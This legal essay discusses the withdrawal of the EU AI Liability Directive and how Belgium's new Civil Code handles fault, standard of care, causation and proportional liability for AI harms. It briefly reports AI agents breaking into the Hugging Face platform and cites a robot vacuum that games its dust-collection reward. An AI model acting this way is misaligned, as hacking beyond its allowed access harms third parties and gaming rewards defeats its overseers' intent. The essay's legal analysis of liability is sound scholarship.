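De Bruyne and Ooms recommended ensuring that judges, especially those who hear tort cases, understand how AI works and what risks it brings. They also recommended more cooperation between disciplines, for instance through policy prototyping, which tests draft rules in practice before they take effect. Ooms and two colleagues had already tested the AI Act's transparency requirements this way. Better technical knowledge would help a judge decide which records an applicant needs, but not whether fault requires personal blame. Prototyping looks more useful for the directive, because a trial with a few recruiters might quickly have exposed the problem with recital 15.

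### Did the directive need to define fault?

Article 1 of the proposal left national rules on "how fault is defined" in place, and the preamble repeats that the directive did not harmonise the conditions for establishing fault. On this reading, Belgian law would have governed blame and foreseeability in Belgian cases. The Commission deliberately did not try to define fault for 27 legal systems, which a short directive about evidence could hardly have done.

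But Article 1 made an exception for the provisions of Articles 3 and 4, which tied fault to a duty of care. The difficulty is clearest when a defendant withholds evidence. The court would then presume that the defendant breached its duty, but if national law also requires blame or foreseeable damage, the text left unclear whether the court would presume these too or the applicant would have to prove them. One sentence in the preamble could have settled this. De Bruyne and his co-authors were right to ask for clarification, but the directive could have worked without a common definition of fault.

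Their argument about fragmentation is harder to answer, because the European Commission had itself presented the directive as a remedy for "27 different liability regimes". The proposal would have left 27 definitions of fault in place and let member states keep rules that were better for victims. Still, it would have given applicants throughout the EU at least the same basic right to evidence and the same presumption, which is more harmonisation than they have today, though less than the Commission promised.

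Philipp Hacker, who called the Commission's approach "half-hearted", preferred a single, fully harmonising regulation, which would have applied directly without member states writing their own versions. But that regulation would have had to settle the questions about blame and foreseeability itself. Frattone warns that harmonising liability regimes from above interferes significantly with national law, and that EU countries have long found it hard to agree on tort law. Governments that had little interest in a modest directive would probably not have accepted a more intrusive regulation.

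Gerhard Wagner doubted that the EU needed a second directive at this stage. He argued that the law should put pressure on the manufacturer, who keeps some influence over an autonomous system through programming and updates, while users lose most of theirs. The product liability proposal already did this, and the AI Liability Directive also targeted mainly providers, who are largely the same companies, because it borrowed its definitions from the AI Act. His argument is convincing for self-driving cars, since the 2024 Directive has its own disclosure rules and presumptions, but not for the job applicant, whose loss product liability does not compensate. A supermarket chain also has more control than the passenger in a self-driving car, because it chooses the software, sets the threshold and can go back to reading applications.

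### The withdrawal

Parliament suspended work on the directive until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission circulated an updated text, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which replaced "user" with "deployer". It also made a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system, or to suspend its use where appropriate, a separate ground for the presumption. The applicant could have used this against a chain that never checked whom its software was rejecting. The provisions on fault and duty of care stayed the same, so the questions that De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing had raised a year earlier remained open.

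The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Parliament's research service published a study in September 2024 recommending that the directive cover general-purpose AI and that the EU move towards a regulation on liability for all software. It also reports that the Legal Affairs Committee held a hearing in January 2025. Voss, who was responsible for the file, planned a draft report for June 2025, with votes in early 2026. He pointed out that the member states had 27 different liability laws, which the directive could bring together. But according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, he would consider dropping the directive if it added no value.

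On 11 February 2025, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes its reason as "no foreseeable agreement". eWeek reported that the Commission would assess whether to make a new proposal or choose another approach.

Parliament was divided. Some members of its Internal Market Committee welcomed the withdrawal, and in May the committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism* reports that Legal Affairs members questioned Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, at length. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports her argument that the directive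 would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. This resembles the criticism from Leuven, but it is a poor reason for having no directive, since national rules on fault, evidence and causation then remain as different as before. It would better support Hacker's regulation.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it on 6 October in its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal before the EU Court of Justice, although Frattone had expected the Court to uphold it if the Commission gave adequate reasons. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against a challenge, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reports that the majority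 was overwhelming.

Some observers suspected that American pressure had led the Commission to withdraw the directive. US Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at the Paris AI summit on 11 February, the day the Commission adopted its work programme. The speech can hardly have been the cause, because the Commission must have prepared the programme beforehand, but earlier pressure from Washington and the technology industry may have contributed. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* discusses the decision in the context of that pressure but adds that the proposal was "always on shaky ground". Frattone also thinks its prospects were poor before the summit. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* says that EU governments generally lacked interest in the proposal from the start.

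The official reason is therefore credible, though the Commission gave up on the proposal before Parliament had produced a draft report. American pressure may partly explain the timing, but none of these accounts shows that it decided the outcome.

### Calls for a replacement in 2026

By the end of October 2026, the Commission had not proposed a successor. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that month that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. On 22 October her colleague Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". In an earlier interview, also cited in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that the Act's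 fines punish companies without compensating victims. He is right, and the 2024 Directive fills only part of that gap.

The debate became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba calls the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wants the directive back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act sufficient.

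Reviving the 2022 text as it stood would do little for a company hacked by an AI agent. The directive's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent does not automatically count as one. The company would have to prove the developer's fault under the applicable national law, without the help of those rules.

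## Fault and AI under the new Belgian Civil Code, 2025 and 2026

Without an EU law on fault, both the hacked company and the rejected job applicant depend on national law. In Belgium that is Book 6 of the Civil Code, which replaced five articles from 1804. Parliament had added only one more in over two centuries, on people with a mental illness. *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* (De Rey, 2025) explains that judges had filled in the rest for so long that people could no longer work out their legal position from the text. Book 6 largely codifies what the courts had already decided, so most of the older research on AI and fault still applies.

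The drafters gave AI little thought, and their preparatory documents mention it only once, in a reference to the new product liability rules. *The Fault-Based Liability Regime in the New Belgian Civil Code and Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of European Tort Law* in 2026, is the first detailed study of how the new fault rules apply to AI. The University of Antwerp lists it among Victor Schollaert's publications, along with *Zaakaansprakelijkheid en artificiële intelligentie (AI) in het Belgisch recht* (2026), a Dutch article on AI and liability for defective things. The listing does not connect the study with CiTiP, but the study addresses questions that De Bruyne had been asking for years.

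### Users and backend operators

*Tort Law and Damage Caused by AI Systems* (2021), a chapter De Bruyne wrote with Van Gool and Gils, begins with real accidents, including one in which a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a South Korean woman asleep on the floor. No legislator would have thought of writing a rule about that, but the general standard of care covers it. For this reason, De Bruyne, Boes and Van Gool called fault liability a safety net in *De regulering van artificiële intelligentie*, a presentation from around 2022. They also warned that the standard is complex to apply to producers and operators.

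The fault standard is easier to apply to users. Someone who sends a self-driving car out in a snowstorm may be at fault for that choice alone if the developer never trained the car for such conditions. A user can also be careless by failing to take over in time, or by grabbing the wheel when the car was coping well. The 2026 article cites an American judge who fined lawyers for filing court papers that cited precedents invented by ChatGPT. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must check their filings.

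A backend operator is a company that keeps defining a system's features and supports it while others use it. Its conduct consists of many decisions about code, training data, updates and security, some of which depend on other suppliers. The victim rarely knows who made which decision, and a judge has few comparable companies to measure the operator against. Judges can consider a defendant's profession and experience, but not character or intelligence. Considering profession and experience helps when the defendant is a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool, because the judge can compare her with many other doctors.

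Book 6 makes it easier to sue the people who helped build an AI system. If a hospital buys diagnostic software from a firm that hired a subcontractor to train the model, the hospital can now sue the subcontractor directly, unless a statute or the contract provides otherwise. The old law did not, in principle, allow this. The subcontractor may use the defences that the firm has under its contract with the hospital, so a cap on compensation could protect both.

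### Is personal blame still necessary?

Article 6.6 no longer mentions personal blame. The 2026 paper describes two advantages of this change for AI. A future EU law on fault would fit into Belgian law more easily, since its drafters would not have to say whether fault includes blame. Leaving out blame would also remove one obstacle to holding an AI system itself liable, as a machine presumably has no capacity for moral judgement. The second advantage is mostly theoretical because, according to the paper, Belgium is unlikely to give AI systems legal personality.

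Kruithof doubts that much has changed. The definition of fault no longer includes blame, but Articles 6.7 and 6.8 excuse people who could not comply with a rule or who made certain kinds of mistake. A driver who has a sudden heart attack and hits a cyclist is not liable under either the old or the new law, so Kruithof is clearly right about that case. The change may still matter in court, since a defendant has to invoke an excuse, and a software company will seldom be able to claim anything like a heart attack.

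### How a judge measures care

Article 6.6 now lists criteria that a judge may use to decide whether someone was careful. The list is open, and no criterion is decisive. For AI, the 2026 paper focuses on whether the damage was foreseeable, what preventing it would have cost, the state of technology and science, and good professional practice.

Belgian judges have seldom weighed costs explicitly. Under the economic version of the test, which the article takes from Deffains, it is a fault to take less than the optimal level of care. That level minimises *C(x) + p(x)L*, where *x* is the level of care, *C(x)* its cost, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *L* the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that having a second doctor check every scan read by a diagnostic tool would prevent expected harm of €250,000 a year. Omitting the check would be a fault if it cost €200,000 a year, but not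 if it cost €300,000. Book 6 does not reduce fault to this calculation, because judges must also consider effort and social effects, such as patients waiting longer for their results. Judges would also need a reliable estimate of *p(x)*, which may not exist for a new AI system.

The state of technology limits what a victim can demand. One hospital was not at fault for lacking a device that few hospitals had at the time, but another had to pay when an outdated heating pad without a proper thermostat burned a young patient. The judge must look at the knowledge available at the time, not at what came later, which is hard in a field where a good safeguard can be outdated within a year. A company's duties also continue after the sale. Belgian scholars already regarded poor maintenance of an installation as a possible fault, and the 2026 article applies the same reasoning to providers who can still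 update their systems.

The criterion of professional practice gives voluntary codes some legal force. In 2019 an EU expert group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight and transparency, and later added a checklist. The EU's AI Office has issued a code of practice for general-purpose models. Nobody has to follow these texts, but a judge can use them to decide what a careful professional would have done. According to the 2026 article, they become binding indirectly, which is a little strong, since a company can still argue that it achieved the same safety in another way. A detailed testing standard will help a judge more than a general call for transparency. Critics object that standards bodies work without much democratic oversight, and this objection is stronger when courts use those bodies' documents to help decide who pays damages.

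### Why obeying the AI Act may not be enough

Breaking a statutory rule that requires specific conduct is automatically a fault in Belgium, unless an excuse applies. Not every article of the AI Act is that specific. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs, and a judge can usually establish whether they did. But Article 26 requires deployers to take "appropriate" measures to follow the instructions for use, and the judge has to decide what was appropriate by applying the standard of the prudent and reasonable person.

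Complying with regulations does not fully protect a company either. Belgian courts required a demolition contractor to take precautions beyond those in its permit, and held that a railway company building unguarded level crossings must meet its general duty of care as well as the regulations. A provider of diagnostic software could therefore satisfy the AI Act and still be at fault, for example by ignoring hospital reports that the tool kept missing one type of tumour. The 2026 article cautions against asking too much, since the Act and other EU digital laws already impose heavy duties. If the provider followed the Act and industry standards, and further safeguards would have been expensive and brought little benefit, it may not have been careless.

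The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until those dates, a victim cannot treat a failure to meet these duties as an automatic fault. She can still argue that a prudent provider would already assess risks and check its training data, and cite the Act as evidence of good practice. A judge may hesitate to accept this argument, because it would in effect impose duties that the EU had just delayed.

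### Does opacity excuse the defendant?

Under Article 6.7, a defendant is not liable if it was impossible to comply with a rule through no fault of his own (force majeure). The judge considers whether the event was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but neither is a strict requirement. According to the 2026 article, this will probably help defendants in AI cases. If a self-driving car suddenly runs a red light, the person supervising it could compare the event to a heart attack at the wheel. A provider might make the same argument about its own model, because nobody could see inside it.

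The article also presents the opposite view, familiar from the self-learning vacuum cleaner, that anyone who releases a system that can develop harmful behaviour should foresee harm. This view is more convincing for providers. It is enough that they could have foreseen some damage, even if they could not have foreseen the victim, the extent of the harm or the exact course of events. The maker of a driving system knows that it will sometimes misread a junction, even if it cannot say which one. The company could also have avoided the risk by testing longer or limiting the system to motorways. The person in the driver's seat has a better case, especially if the car gave no warning and she had two seconds to react.

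According to the preparatory documents, however, defendants who foresaw harm are at fault only if they also failed to take the necessary precautions. Every provider knows that its model will make mistakes, so if foreseeing harm were sufficient, fault liability would turn into strict liability. Most disputes should then depend on which tests or limits a careful provider would have used. The 2026 article calls for more research on when an unpredictable output amounts to force majeure, and Belgian judges may well disagree on this until the Court of Cassation rules.

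### When using AI is careful

Herbosch's *The diligent use of AI systems* looks at the problem from the user's side. He wrote it at KU Leuven's Centre for Methodology of Law, which is separate from CiTiP. He observes that many lawyers list the difficult features of AI and conclude that a new regime is desirable. He prefers to start with how tort law already judges whether a risk was acceptable.

Herbosch uses "autonomy" in an everyday sense, to mean uncertainty about what a system will do. A vending machine's programmer decides which button releases which drink, whereas in machine learning the programmer writes rules that help the system work out a suitable output through training. Errors can come from poor data or from a small mistake in how the programmer defined success. Herbosch gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust in order to collect it again, because its programmer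 rewarded it for collecting dust. He weighs these risks against the benefits of AI, noting that many systems do better than people on average and are often faster and cheaper.

If the use of AI is an ordinary risk, a user who relies on a well-tested system is probably careful even if it sometimes fails. The user becomes careless when he uses the system for something it was not built to do, or keeps using it after it has started to malfunction. Comparing the system's performance with that of humans has limits, because a system that does well on average may still miss an unusual scan that a doctor would have recognised at once. Herbosch adds that the same assessment can matter in contract law, where a careless user may find it harder to annul a bad contract that his system helped to make.

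In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) writes that many scholars assume AI is uniquely disruptive and therefore reject liability for developers and deployers. He calls this "technological exceptionalism" and points out that human decisions are imperfect too. Belgian law supports him to some extent, since judges have applied the same standard of care to railways and hospital equipment. But a judge can ask a driver why he braked late, and may not be able to get a useful explanation of a neural network's decision.

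### Is a stolen voice a fault or a damage?

Under the old law, damage was a sufficiently certain injury to a legitimate personal interest. Article 6.24 now defines it as the economic and non-economic consequences of infringing a legally protected interest. This leaves some doubt about how to classify infringements of rights. Many Belgian scholars, including Bocken, regard infringing a right as a fault, because others are forbidden to interfere with that right. The drafters agreed, so they did not list it separately in the definition of fault. But they also gave infringements of personality rights and intellectual property as examples of the interests on which damage is based.

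The 2026 article illustrates the problem with a deepfake that imitates someone's voice. If the infringement counts as a fault, a singer whose voice was imitated has to prove that the clip used her voice unlawfully and what harm followed, such as lost fees or distress. If it counts as damage, she must also prove that someone broke a rule or acted carelessly. The article favours treating the infringement as a fault, which is also the dominant view among Belgian scholars.

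The classification will usually not change the result if the singer sues the person who made the clip, since deliberately faking her voice is imprudent anyway. If he did it for profit, the court can also award her some or all of his net profit under Article 6.31. If he is under 16, his parents are strictly liable for the damage his fault causes. The classification matters more if she sues the company whose software produced the voice, because it would be far easier to show that the output infringed her right than that the company should have blocked it. The job applicant faces the same question when hiring software discriminates against her.

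### Causes near and remote

The but-for test, in which the judge asks whether the damage would have occurred even if the defendant had acted lawfully, is hard to apply to AI. Suppose a chatbot falsely states that a user killed his partner, and the user can prove that the developer skipped a test. Chatbots from careful developers also invent facts, so the false statement might have appeared even if the developer had run the test. The user therefore cannot show with certainty that skipping it harmed him.

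The but-for test can also make liability too broad. Belgian law treats all necessary causes as equal, so a small mistake can make someone liable for a disaster. The 2026 article gives the example of a driver who does not accept a software update and whose car then causes an accident that releases toxic substances into a river. Article 6.18 now lets a judge reject liability if the link between the act and the damage is so remote that imposing liability would be "manifestly unreasonable". The judge considers in particular whether the damage was an unlikely result of the act and whether the act contributed meaningfully to it. Foreseeability thus affects both whether someone is liable and for how much, a point that *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law: Implications for the Foreseeability of Damage* develops.

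This could protect a junior analyst who enters slightly wrong figures into a trading model. Other teams then change the data and the model for months before it makes trades that disrupt the market. The driver with the outdated software is a harder case. If the update corrected the braking, a crash is the expected result of refusing it, and only the pollution is unusual. The word "manifestly" also means that judges should use the exception rarely.

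### Dividing the bill when the cause is uncertain

Under Article 6.22, a victim who can prove a fault but not that it caused the damage receives compensation in proportion to the likelihood that it did. No minimum likelihood applies, but it must be more than a guess. For example, using invented figures, if the test the developer missed would have had a 30% chance of preventing €10,000 of damage, the man slandered by the chatbot would receive €3,000. Belgian courts could already reach a similar result by compensating a victim for the loss of a chance.

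The 2026 article applies the rule to a hospital tool that learns from new patient data and wrongly gives a critically ill patient low priority. If the developer did not foresee this and the hospital followed standard protocols, it is doubtful that the patient has a claim. Article 6.22 relaxes the proof of causation, but she must still prove that someone was at fault.

Article 6.23 covers damage that any of several people may have caused. *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium* (Dheu, De Bruyne and colleagues, 2024) explains that Belgium has no special liability regime for self-driving cars, so victims depend on the existing rules. A pedestrian would normally begin with the separate legislation that protects vulnerable road users. Leaving that legislation and insurance aside, suppose that a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian and she suffers €200,000 of damage. She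 proves four faults, any one of which could have caused the error, but nobody can establish which did. The percentages below are invented.

| Defendant | Fault | Likelihood that it caused the accident | Compensation owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Skipped tests at night | 40% | €80,000 |
| Data company | Mislabelled training images | 30% | €60,000 |
| Sensor supplier | Calibrated the camera badly | 20% | €40,000 |
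| Owner | Ignored an important update | 10% | €20,000 |

If the sensor supplier proves that the camera recorded the pedestrian clearly, it owes nothing. The judge would logically recalculate the other likelihoods, since one explanation has been ruled out. The developer's share rises to 50%, or €100,000, the data company's to 37.5%, or €75,000, and the owner's to 12.5%, or €25,000. Each defendant owes only its own share, so if the data company is bankrupt, the pedestrian loses €75,000. She also receives less if there was a real chance that even a faultless system would have missed her.

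Estimating the percentages would be the hardest part of a real case. There may be no accident data for that version of the software, and each defendant will hire its own experts. Another obstacle is that Article 6.23 applies only to "similar" acts. Two companies that each supplied faulty training images would probably qualify. A judge might decide that the article does not cover an owner who ignored an update together with a developer who skipped a test, because their acts are quite different.
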